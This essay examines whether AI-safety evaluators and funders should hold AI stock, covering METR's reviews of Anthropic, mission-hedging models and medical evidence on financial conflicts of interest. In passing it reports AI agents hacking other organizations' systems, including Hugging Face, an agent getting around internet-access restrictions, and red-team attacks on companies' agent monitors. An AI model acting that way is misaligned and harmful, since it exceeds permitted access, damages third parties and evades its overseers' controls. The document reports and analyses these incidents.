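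In October, METR published another review, covering the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up METR's position that month in much the same way, writing that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. This pattern is evidence against the idea that METR exaggerates risk. It is weaker evidence against the idea that METR is lenient, since METR has criticized Anthropic's reasoning several times without rejecting its main conclusion about risk.

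Comparisons between companies are more useful here, and METR has run similar exercises at two of them. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. The brief descriptions don't show how serious these were, but METR clearly found fault with Anthropic as well as its competitor.

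METR's largest study of Anthropic appeared on November 5, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR, in a companion review, said Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the work was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

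Accusing Anthropic of understating a risk just before its IPO doesn't look lenient, though investors may have been glad to hear that the company was speeding up. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, made a comment that was less likely to please Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

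METR also discounted evidence that could have made its assessment more alarming. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR called this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees had put little effort into their answers and faster individual work doesn't mean the whole company speeds up as much. METR warned that its main measure, which covers tasks that are easy to check, might also overstate the real improvement.

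Outsiders can't test much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had cut something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that METR had had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Even if he is right, a reader who already distrusts METR has little reason to change their mind. The missing pages could give reasons to be more or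 less worried than METR's summary suggests.

### Working inside Anthropic

Anthropic has since offered METR better terms for a different project. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA reported that METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can still remove material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built. This right is much narrower than the one it had over the November study, from which it could cut anything non-public.

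The new access is consistent with either view of METR. Anthropic might have chosen METR because it expected gentle treatment, or because METR has the skills and a record of finding faults. Access also makes criticism better informed, since METR could hardly have concluded that the August report understated the speedup without seeing internal data.

Gyges has two objections that don't depend on anyone's shares. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands, so six people can examine very little of what the company does. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove a supervisor for being too strict. The risk of losing access would give METR a reason to be careful about what it publishes even if Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn sold all their AI shares.

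A separate agreement may provide a fairer test of whether METR favors Anthropic. In September, Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organizations' systems. METR had already investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If METR is much gentler about Anthropic's incidents and the facts don't justify it, the charge of leniency will be considerably stronger.

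## Does AI stock pay out when safety money is most needed?

Owning AI stock can make people trust a safety organization less, so a mission hedge is worthwhile only if the shares reliably pay more when money does more good. Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should invest, tested this in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, using data up to the spring of 2022. He concluded that people who fund AI safety should probably invest their next dollar elsewhere.

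### Dickens's model

In Dickens's model, a funder sells a little of what it already owns, such as shares in one technology company, and buys either a basket of AI stocks or a diversified portfolio. Dickens assumed that the value of a dollar rises in proportion to the speed of AI progress, and calculated which purchase would do more good.

He compared AI stocks with a global mix of stocks and bonds at the same level of risk by allowing for *leverage*, or investing borrowed money. Without leverage, he expected AI stocks to return 7% a year and the global mix 5%, but the value of AI stocks swings nearly three times as widely. If the funder borrows at 2% until the returns on each have a standard deviation (how far they typically stray from their average) of 30%, the global mix returns about 12% a year and AI stocks about 8%. AI stocks would then have to do four percentage points better than usual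 to match the global mix.

He also tried a *factor portfolio*, which concentrates on cheap stocks and stocks that have recently done well, because both have tended to beat the market. He expected it to return about 19% at the same risk.

The result then depends mainly on how much AI progress varies from year to year and how closely share prices follow it. AI progress has no single standard measure, so Dickens used three proxies.

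| Substitute for AI progress | Data | Standard deviation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Industry revenue | 66 industries, 1973–2013 | 18–20% |
| Scores on AI tests | Dozens of tests, 1984–2019 | 15% |
| Forecasts of human-level AI | Metaculus, a forecasting site, to April 2022 | 4–9% |

He assumed that AI revenue would vary about as much as a typical industry's. He calculated how much the best AI systems' test scores had improved each year on tasks such as chess and image recognition. He converted forecasts into a speed of progress by dividing one by the number of years remaining, so if the expected wait fell from 20 years to 10, the speed had doubled. He considered the revenue data the most robust and the least relevant, and the forecasts the reverse.

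Share prices followed these measures only loosely. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its stock returns averaged 0.21, and it was 0.04 after the movements of the whole market were subtracted. An index of chipmakers had a correlation of 0.17 with AI test scores from 2008 to 2021, but the correlation for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was almost as high at 0.15.

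Dickens estimated that a simple basket of AI stocks would have a correlation of 0.3 with AI progress at best, and he doubted that a carefully chosen one could exceed 0.5. At 0.3, share price movements account for only 9% of the variation in progress.

When he put these figures into the model, AI stocks usually did worse than the other portfolios. To beat the global mix, they needed a correlation of at least 0.25 if progress varied by 20% a year, 0.3 if it varied by 15%, and 0.5 if it varied by 10%. They did worse than the factor portfolio even on optimistic figures.

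He thought it 70% likely that safety donors shouldn't move their next dollar into a mission hedge. That doesn't rule out holding some AI stock as a hedge. When he used the model to optimize the whole portfolio, the best hedge was between 5% and 24% of the endowment, but this assumed also holding a diversified portfolio worth three to five times the endowment, bought mostly with borrowed money.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

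Few charities would borrow on that scale. Dickens estimated that even a well-diversified portfolio with his target level of risk would have lost about 70% of its value in the 2008 recession, a loss that a board with a legal duty of prudence would struggle to justify.

He conceded that an investor who can't borrow should probably buy some AI stock as a hedge, because the global mix loses most of its advantage without leverage. But according to an appendix, the best overall portfolio for an investor who can borrow up to one dollar for each dollar of their own contains no hedge.

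AI stocks are also the better choice if they beat the market by enough. If progress varies by 10% a year and the correlation is only 0.2, they need to beat the market by one percentage point a year to do better than the leveraged global mix, or by ten points to do better than the factor portfolio.

The assumption about the value of money matters at least as much. In another version of the model, a funder invests until powerful AI arrives and then spends everything, so the money has less time to grow if AI comes early. Dickens found no realistic inputs to this version that favored moving the next dollar into AI stocks.

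### How the numbers look now

Dickens wrote before ChatGPT came out, when AI was a small part of Google's business and had little effect on its share price. A basket of chip stocks today is more closely tied to AI than anything he could test. Data centers brought in 92% of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Anadolu Agency's *Global chip, tech stocks swing sharply amid AI boom and valuation concerns*.

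AI revenue has also grown much faster than revenue in a typical industry. Anthropic took in about $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, and its annualized revenue reached $10 billion by the end of 2025. But growing tenfold every year is very steady, so these figures don't show that its revenue varied more in the sense that matters for a hedge. Share prices already include the growth investors expect, so a hedge pays out only when AI moves faster than they expected.

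METR estimates that Anthropic was recently improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is better evidence that progress itself varies a lot. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company, but a doubling would be far outside the range of 4% to 20% a year. More variation doesn't necessarily favor the hedge, though. When Dickens tried 51% a year, AI stocks needed a correlation of at least 0.4 to beat the global mix, which was more than they needed at 20%.

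*How markets react to new models*

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Over the three days around a release, the stocks most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points, after adjusting for the market's movements. The gap was only 0.3 points around 36 releases by other developers.

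This supports the idea behind the hedge, but the effect is small. A basket of AI stocks as volatile as the one Dickens assumed would typically move about 2.7% over three days, so most of its movement would have other causes.

Bonds also seem to react to AI releases. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster progress. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so a charity with long-term government bonds would have gained a little from the same news. An evaluator could own these bonds without having a stake in any company it tests.

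Some kinds of progress have hurt AI stocks. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model appeared to match leading American systems at a much lower cost, and Nvidia lost 17% of its value in a day. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares this with the reaction to Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July 2026. Markets responded strongly both times, and the response to Kimi K3 was almost immediate. Part of the response to R1 came from its claimed efficiency rather than its abilities. Other events, including earnings reports and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, could explain some of the July movements.

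Both models are open, so anyone can download and run them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found weak signs of a wider pattern in which the shares of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024. The estimates are imprecise, but the possibility matters to a safety funder because a capable model that no company can withdraw may greatly increase the need for safety work while reducing the value of American AI shares.

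Other investors may also have made the hedge expensive. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models people who buy AI stocks as insurance against losing their income to AI. If an event that causes this loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI stocks in the model cost roughly twice as much as other stocks for the same dividends. Anyone who buys at those prices should expect a lower return in years without such an event.

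Chen wrote only the preface to the paper, and AI agents generated almost all of the rest. He says that one of its propositions, which is not about share prices, is incorrect as written. The paper is more useful as an illustration than as an estimate, but it describes a real problem. A charity that wants the same insurance as everyone else has to pay the same price for it, and the worked example for mission hedging showed that even a modest shortfall in average return sharply reduces the best amount to hold.

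### Estimates from −1.1% to 24% a year

People using simpler models than Dickens's reached very different answers. In an online discussion of mission hedging, one commenter assumed that AI stocks would return 20% a year for ten years if powerful AI came soon, and less than the market if it didn't. The commenter also assumed that money would be ten times as useful if powerful AI came soon. On these assumptions, putting the whole portfolio in AI stocks was worth as much to a donor as an extra 2% a year in returns.

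Another commenter objected that the estimate ignored how volatility reduces long-run growth. A portfolio that gains 50% and then loses 50% has an average return of zero, but it turns $100 into $75. If the market grows by 5% a year in the long run, and AI stocks have the same average return but twice the volatility, AI stocks grow by only about 1.6% a year. After correcting for this effect, the commenter put the value of the hedge at −1.1% a year, but was only about 60% confident of having done the correction properly.

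The same commenter then kept the lower return but assumed that money would be 100 times as useful, rather than 10 times, if AI came soon. Under that assumption, the hedge was worth 24% a year. No one has a good way to tell which multiplier is closer to the truth, and either could be far too high.

A small hedge in AI stocks can be sensible even when the value for a portfolio made up entirely of them is negative. The second commenter found that the best mix was about 8% AI stocks and 92% the global market, but called the inputs fairly arbitrary.

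### Worlds where the hedge fails

All of these estimates assume that fast progress makes AI stocks rise and that the funder can still spend the gains usefully. Either assumption could fail. A serious accident might cause AI stocks to fall just as governments became willing to listen to safety experts. Strict new rules could also lower stock prices, at a time when evaluators would need money to check whether companies were following them.

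The money could also arrive too late to spend, as Hillebrandt warned. In Chen's model, a higher chance of extinction makes AI stocks less valuable relative to other stocks, because no one would be left to collect the gains.

A government could also seize the shares by taking over AI developers in an emergency, or freeze shares that foreigners own. Both are most likely when AI is important enough for governments to fight over, which is when a safety funder would be counting on the shares.

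The earlier worked example roughly shows how much these risks matter. In it, AI stock gains 60% if progress is fast and loses 40% if it is slow, and the best holding is 73% if money counts double in the fast state. The table shows how that holding changes. In the last column, AI stock gains more in the remaining fast worlds, enough to keep its average return at 10%.

| Change to the example | Best holding if other returns stay the same | Best holding if the average return stays at 10% |
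|---|---|---|
| No change | 73% | 73% |
| AI stock falls 40% after an accident in a quarter of fast worlds | 0% | 44% |
| A government seizes the shares in a tenth of fast worlds | 20% | 40% |
| Money buys nothing in half of fast worlds | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the fairer test if investors already pay less for the shares because of these risks. In that column, an occasional accident or seizure shrinks the hedge to little more than half its original size. An even chance that money is useless in the fast state eliminates the hedge, because a dollar is then worth no more there, on average, than in the slow state.

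### When other donors get rich too

When the AI industry moves fast, other donors get rich too. If their grants have already funded the best projects, an extra dollar goes to something less useful. Safety work might matter twice as much when AI moves fast, but if other donors had four times as much to spend, each extra dollar could do half as much good as it would when AI moves slowly.

With that weight, the best position in the worked example changes from buying 73% to selling 73%. The funder would make a *short sale* of $73 million of AI shares, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later. It would put the proceeds and its own $100 million in the index fund. It would have $147 million to spend if progress were slow, because it could buy the shares back cheaply, and $73 million if progress were fast.

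A real charity shouldn't short AI shares like this. If the shares rose by 160%, buying them back would use up the whole endowment, and AI shares have sometimes risen by more than that. A funder that held no AI stock would get most of the protection without that danger. The larger risk is buying AI stock as a hedge when the objection is right. A funder that held 73% in AI stock because it thought money counted double, when money actually counted half, would do as much good as if it had lost 16% of its endowment. If it thought double and half were equally likely, it should hold about 24%.

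The strength of the objection depends on what other donors own. Suppose a small funder joins a field whose other donors have all their money in AI stock. For each $100 they started with, they will have $160 in the fast state and $60 in the slow one. The small funder's dollar then does more good in the fast state only if safety work matters at least 2.7 times as much there. If the other donors had half their money in AI stock, the threshold would be about 1.6.

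Much of the money that might go to AI safety depends on AI stock, especially Anthropic's. The founders' pledges roughly tripled in value between February and November 2026. Some new donors may fund the same projects as the old ones. Coefficient Giving has set up funds that other people can join, and uses its website to invite donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, as Transformer reported.

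Critics of MacAskill's proposal to save money for the intelligence explosion make the same argument about timing. They say $1 billion given now might provide half of a year's safety funding, but if the donor waits for it to grow tenfold, everyone else's AI shares will have grown tenfold too. They imagine other donors giving $1 trillion a year by then, so the donor's $10 billion would equal 1% of that. The $1 trillion figure seems far too high, because the roughly 20% of Anthropic promised to the public good was worth about $300 billion in total, not per year, at the November valuation, and much of it may go to other causes. But the argument still holds if other donors' giving grows about as fast as the investment.

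Safety money could also be badly needed if AI stocks crashed, because many safety groups would lose funding at once. A donor whose money was elsewhere could keep good ones open. FTX's collapse created this kind of shortage in 2022. A diversified endowment would be most useful in such a crash, even though AI progress might have slowed.

The objection is weaker if safety work can absorb much more money without becoming less useful. Buying AI labor in bulk might make that possible, though no one has tried it at the scale of tens of billions of dollars. The objection is also weaker while the new donors' shares are locked up, because the donors can't yet use that wealth to fund the same work as other grantmakers.

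### A rough check against 2026

In 2026, AI advanced quickly and its dangers became much more visible, so AI shares held as a hedge should have paid out, and for most of the year they did. Anadolu Agency reported that a fund of American-listed chip stocks was up 67.7% for the year at the end of July. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November, although some of the increase was new money from investors.

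The hedge did badly in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. The main American chip index fell 21%, its worst month since October 2008, according to Mint's *Wall Street’s Favorite Bet Comes Undone as Chips Whipsaw Market*. A safety funder that had put $73 million into the chip fund in January would have had about $157 million at the end of June and $122 million at the end of July.

The attack can't explain most of this fall, which came before the public knew about it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20. *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25% Sandisk、美光最慘* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reports that the index had already lost 18.2% since the start of the month by the close on July 17.

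Mint attributed the fall to doubts about whether technology companies could keep spending so much on AI, and to competition from cheaper open models. The companies' results were still strong. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 37% in the second quarter, its fastest growth in 18 quarters. A funder that had hedged against AI progress would have lost money in July even though businesses were using more AI than ever.

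July also showed the danger of borrowing to invest in AI. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with large bets on the AI boom, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares because its lenders demanded more collateral. A charity that had borrowed one dollar for each dollar of its own and put everything in the chip fund would have lost about 44% that month. If its lenders had forced it to sell, it would also have missed the rebound on the last two days of July.

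OpenAI's training pauses would be a more direct test. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. A developer stopping because its models are dangerous is the worst case for the hedge, since it gives outsiders a reason to spend more on safety and investors a reason to expect slower growth. But OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly, and there doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how other AI stocks reacted.

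One year of data can't establish a correlation, especially when most AI stocks rose for much of that year. For a safety organization that might need its money in a particular month, what happened in July matters more than the annual gain. An evaluator that had to hire investigators right after the attack would have sold its shares near their lowest price of the summer, while a foundation planning grants over several years could have waited to sell.

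## Does owning shares change what researchers and institutions conclude?

Medical researchers who own shares in the company behind a treatment report good results for it more often than other researchers do. This fits the argument that AI stock would bias an evaluator, but it doesn't prove that the shares cause the good results. Most of the evidence is about company funding, consulting work and speaking fees. Researchers have very rarely studied share ownership separately, and the evidence on shares owned by institutions is mainly individual cases.

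### Company funding

The largest body of research compares medical studies funded by companies with those funded by governments or charities. Bekelman, Li and Gross (2003), in *Scope and Impact of Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, pooled eight analyses covering 1,140 studies. They found that the odds of a conclusion favorable to industry were 3.6 times as high when industry had sponsored the study. If half of the other studies favored industry, 78% of the sponsored ones would. They also reported that about two-thirds of academic institutions owned shares in start-ups that sponsored research there.

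*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies found the sponsor's product effective 27% more often than other studies did, and reached favorable conclusions 34% more often. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second.

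The usual signs of a badly run trial didn't explain the difference. Company trials were better at blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often than in other trials, which suggests that some of the favoritism comes in when people interpret the data.

These comparisons have a serious weakness, because companies and governments don't test the same things. A company rarely pays for a large trial unless it expects the drug to work, so its trials might succeed more often even if everyone involved were objective.

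Newer studies reduce this problem by comparing trials of similar treatments for the same condition. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight such studies, covering 2,725 trials. Overall, company funding made no clear difference to how well treatments seemed to work. However, trials at high risk of funder influence exaggerated the benefit by about 12% on average (plausible range 3% to 21%).

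*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project that has collected data on 4,936 trials. Its preliminary estimate, from about a fifth of them, is that company funding exaggerates benefits by 10%. These effects can't be compared directly with an odds ratio of 3.6, because the numbers measure different things. A 10% exaggeration could turn many borderline failures into successes.

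Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested exactly the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. In a draft of the paper, she estimated that a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Measurable differences between the trials didn't explain this, but publication bias seemed important. A company can make a drug look better by publishing only the trials with favorable results, without influencing any researcher's judgment.

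An evaluator could do something similar by publishing only the tests that make a developer look good. But the company-funding studies mostly cover sponsors with some power over the research, and owning a company's shares doesn't give the company that power. Anthropic's right to cut non-public information from METR's November study is closer to that kind of power than AI stock in an endowment would be.

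### Authors who own shares

The most useful study of ownership is *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, by Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017). They examined 509 randomized trials that three leading medical journals published between 2013 and 2015. One researcher recorded each trial's result before looking at who had funded the trial or what financial interests its authors had declared. A trial counted as favorable if the new treatment did significantly better than the alternative on the trial's main measure.

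At least one author owned shares in the funding company in 81 of the trials, and 75% of these had favorable results, compared with 40% of the other trials. After adjusting for who funded the trial and for other financial ties, such as grants and consulting fees, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found an odds ratio of 3.53. That would raise a 40% chance of a favorable result to 70%, with a plausible range of 51% to 84%. Share ownership was the only financial tie that still had a clear association with favorable results.

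Nearly all of the trials with shareholding authors were company-funded, so the shares may only be a sign of company funding. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado don't compare company-funded trials with and without shareholders, but their totals limit what such a comparison could show. Of the 81 trials with shareholders, 61 had favorable results and seven had mixed funding. Even if all seven were favorable, so were 54 of the other 74, which were company-funded.

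| Trials funded only by companies | Number | Favorable results |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author owned shares | 74 | 54 to 61 (73% to 82%) |
| No author owned shares | 74 | 32 to 39 (43% to 53%) |

The gap is therefore at least 20 percentage points among company-funded trials alone. Funding is unlikely to explain the whole result, but other explanations remain. Many companies pay their employees partly in shares, and 76% of the company-funded trials had at least one author employed by the company. The shareholders may often have worked for large companies testing their most promising drugs. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado warn that the ties overlap and that readers should interpret the adjusted figures cautiously.

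An odds ratio in their tables, for trials with mixed funding, also doesn't match the number of trials given beside it, though the unadjusted figure for share ownership does. They mention an earlier study of heart trials that found no link between authors' shares and favorable results, and suggest that its authors may have disclosed too few of their holdings. That could be right, but the evidence that shares specifically have an effect would still come largely from one study.

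*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) examined a wider range of ties in 195 drug trials from 2013. It focused on each trial's first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions. Results were positive in 78% of the trials where at least one of these authors had a tie to the drug's maker, compared with 52% of the rest. After adjusting for funding, the odds ratio was 3.57. However, only 10% of the investigators owned shares, and the study counted shares together with consulting fees, travel money and other ties, so its main result can't isolate the effect of owning shares.

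Drug advisory committees allow a different test, because all the members of a committee see the same evidence. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined votes by the experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration on whether to approve drugs. The data covered 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, according to The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest*. About a quarter of the reported financial interests included ownership.

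Experts with ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote in its favor. Experts with ties to several companies didn't, which the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016) called surprising. Perhaps each expert's interests in different companies offset each other, or perhaps companies compete to hire the most respected experts, who are also harder to sway.

Even a real bias may not change many decisions. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes research that found members' financial interests had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. On average, only 13% of a committee's members had an interest in the company, or one or two people on a committee of twelve, so most voters had no stake. An evaluator that owns AI stock lacks this protection, because everyone who works on the report is employed by the organization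 that holds the stock.

### Selection or influence

Influence is hard to distinguish from selection in all these studies of personal ties. A company may hire researchers who already think well of its drug, and researchers may buy shares because they have seen promising early data. Ahn and colleagues adjusted for many features of the trials, including size, phase and medical specialty, and the association hardly changed, but they couldn't adjust for what the investigators believed before they had any tie to the company.

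There is some direct evidence of influence. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of 3,247 scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which 15.5% admitted to changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder. That is worrying, but the figure covers only pressure that scientists noticed and were willing to admit to. It would not include someone whose shares gradually made them more optimistic about a drug without their noticing.

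The distinction between selection and influence matters more to the owner of the shares than to outsiders. If trials with shareholding authors are more favorable for any reason other than the drug itself, a doctor has reason to read them skeptically. But a safety organization deciding whether to sell its AI stock needs to know what the sale would change. If Anthropic employees give shares mostly to groups that already like Anthropic, those groups would probably publish the same opinions after selling, though readers might trust those opinions more.

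Financial interests and professional loyalties can also favor the same conclusion. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) describes EXCEL, a trial of two treatments for a blocked heart artery. Cardiologists open the artery with a small tube called a stent, while surgeons create a path around the blockage. After five years, more of the stent patients had died, but the researchers played this down in their manuscript, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned in protest. The stent maker had sponsored the trial, and several authors had financial ties to the company. Cardiologists also had a professional reason to prefer stents, so removing the money might not have changed the manuscript.

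Drake Thomas of Anthropic guessed that his social circle biased him far more than his shares did. Medical research can't confirm this. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues found only a few studies on the effects of non-financial interests, most of them hard to interpret. For example, a scientist who has built a career on a theory might defend it to protect that career, or because the evidence convinced them in the first place. Researchers also disclose non-financial interests much less often. In one sample of 200 trials, they disclosed financial interests in 57% and non-financial interests in 4%.

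### Experiments on self-serving judgment

Psychologists can rule out selection by assigning people to a side at random. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students estimated the value of a fictional company. Some played its buyer or seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The researchers then offered the auditors a reward for matching impartial experts' estimate of the value. The seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher than the buyer's auditors, so the auditors seem to have at least partly believed their own biased figures.

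Professional training didn't prevent this bias. In another of their experiments, 139 working auditors judged ambiguous accounting decisions. They were about 30% more likely to accept a company's accounts when they imagined the company had hired them. No client was paying them and the accounts weren't real, which makes the result more striking but the experiment less like an actual audit.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that show when the bias arises. Pairs of students took opposite sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and predicted how much a judge would award. Their predictions differed by about $18,500 on average when they learned their side before reading the evidence, but by only about $7,000 when they learned it afterwards. People seem to take in evidence differently once they know which answer would benefit them. An evaluator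 that sold its shares after testing a model but before writing the report might therefore be too late to avoid the bias.

Warning the students about the bias didn't reduce it. They became better at guessing what the other side would consider fair, but their own predictions stayed just as far apart, perhaps because they thought the warning applied mainly to their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700. An evaluator could likewise have its staff write down the best case against their conclusion, whether or not it owns any shares. But the experiment was short and had small stakes, so it can't show whether the method would work year after year with millions of dollars involved.

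*Disclosure*

Disclosing an interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it more closely. Advisers paid more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more for high estimates suggested about $20 on average if they didn't have to disclose this, and about $24 if they did.

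The people making the estimates discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. The researchers suggested that advisers might feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning, or might exaggerate more because they expect people to discount their advice. An evaluator has a reputation to protect and colleagues who check its work, so it might not behave like an adviser in a one-off experiment. Still, readers couldn't tell from a disclosure of its shares how much to adjust its conclusions.

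Doctors may not trust a drug trial any less when they are told that a company funded it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomized experiment, showed general practitioners summaries of company-funded drug trials. Some summaries named the funder, some also gave the authors' financial interests, and some gave neither. The experiment found no evidence that this information greatly affected the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. The doctors may already have assumed that a company had paid for the trial.

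Some investigators also don't disclose their ties. Ahn and colleagues searched publications, websites and patent records for unreported ties and found them for 34 investigators, about 15% of all those with ties, even though the journals had given them all the chance to disclose.

### Three institutions with a stake

No experiment has randomly given shares to a hospital or university, so the evidence about institutions comes mainly from cases that attracted attention because something went wrong or a lot of money was involved.

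The best-known case is the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder. In September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with an experimental gene therapy, and he died four days later. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded Genovo, a company that supplied about a fifth of the institute's budget. Wilson and the university both owned part of Genovo. When another company bought it in 2000, Wilson received shares worth about $13.5 million and the university received shares worth about $1.4 million.

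Federal investigators found serious faults in how the trial was run. The researchers had treated Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit, and they hadn't properly reported side effects in earlier patients. The university later paid the government about $517,000 to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. Nobody showed that the university's stake had caused any of these decisions, and the stake was tiny beside an endowment of about $3 billion. Wilson's personal stake was nearly ten times the university's, and his scientific reputation also depended on gene therapy.

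The consent form disclosed that the university, Wilson and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome. This met the duty to disclose but did not correct the faults in the trial.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2005 that the Cleveland Clinic had invested in a venture capital fund that owned part of AtriCure, whose devices surgeons used to treat an irregular heartbeat. The Clinic's chief executive, the heart surgeon Toby Cosgrove, had also invested in the fund and had served on AtriCure's board. The Clinic's surgeons had used AtriCure's device on more than a thousand patients and promoted the procedure, although the Food and Drug Administration hadn't approved the device for that purpose.

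The stake gave the Clinic a reason to favor the device, but no one showed that it changed the surgeons' choices. American doctors may legally use an approved device for purposes other than the approved ones, and the surgeons may have thought this one was the best available. It's also hard to distinguish the institution's interest from its chief executive's. The case shows that it is hard to separate investment from other work when one person has authority over both.

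The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had much more money at stake. It gave Vertex Pharmaceuticals and a company that Vertex later bought about $150 million to develop drugs for the disease, in return for royalties on the drugs' sales. Regulators approved the first drug, Kalydeco, in 2012, and Vertex charged around $300,000 a year for it. In November 2014 the foundation sold its royalty rights to an investment firm for $3.3 billion.

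The foundation owned royalties on drug sales rather than shares in the company, but the conflict was similar. It represented patients who needed affordable drugs but earned more when the drugs cost more. Critics asked whether it could push Vertex hard for lower prices. There is no proof that the royalties made it hold back, and it had other reasons not to antagonize the company developing its patients' best treatments. Selling the royalty rights largely removed its financial interest in future prices, but Kalydeco's high price had already helped make those rights valuable.

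Each of the three institutions had a clear reason to favor a company, but nobody proved that this reason changed a decision. That is weak evidence that the stakes were harmless, because investigators can rarely find out what an institution would have done without its shares. The cases also don't prove that institutional ownership corrupts research, though some people cite them as proof. All three institutions drew public suspicion, which later led universities and hospitals to write policies on institutional stakes.

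### Whether an endowment works like personal wealth

A researcher who personally owns shares keeps any profit, but someone who works for a charity that owns shares does not, and may not know what is in the endowment. If the evaluator described earlier lost $400,000 on its shares after publishing a warning, its engineers would lose none of their own money.

The trial evidence gives some support to this distinction. Ahn and colleagues separate research funding, which they treat as a professional gain because it goes to the institution, from money that goes to investigators personally. Personal ties still predicted positive results after they adjusted for funding. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found that company funding no longer predicted favorable results after adjusting for authors' shares and other ties, though the range of plausible effects was wide. If an endowment affects people more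 like a research grant than like their own savings, the figures for personal shareholders probably overstate the danger.

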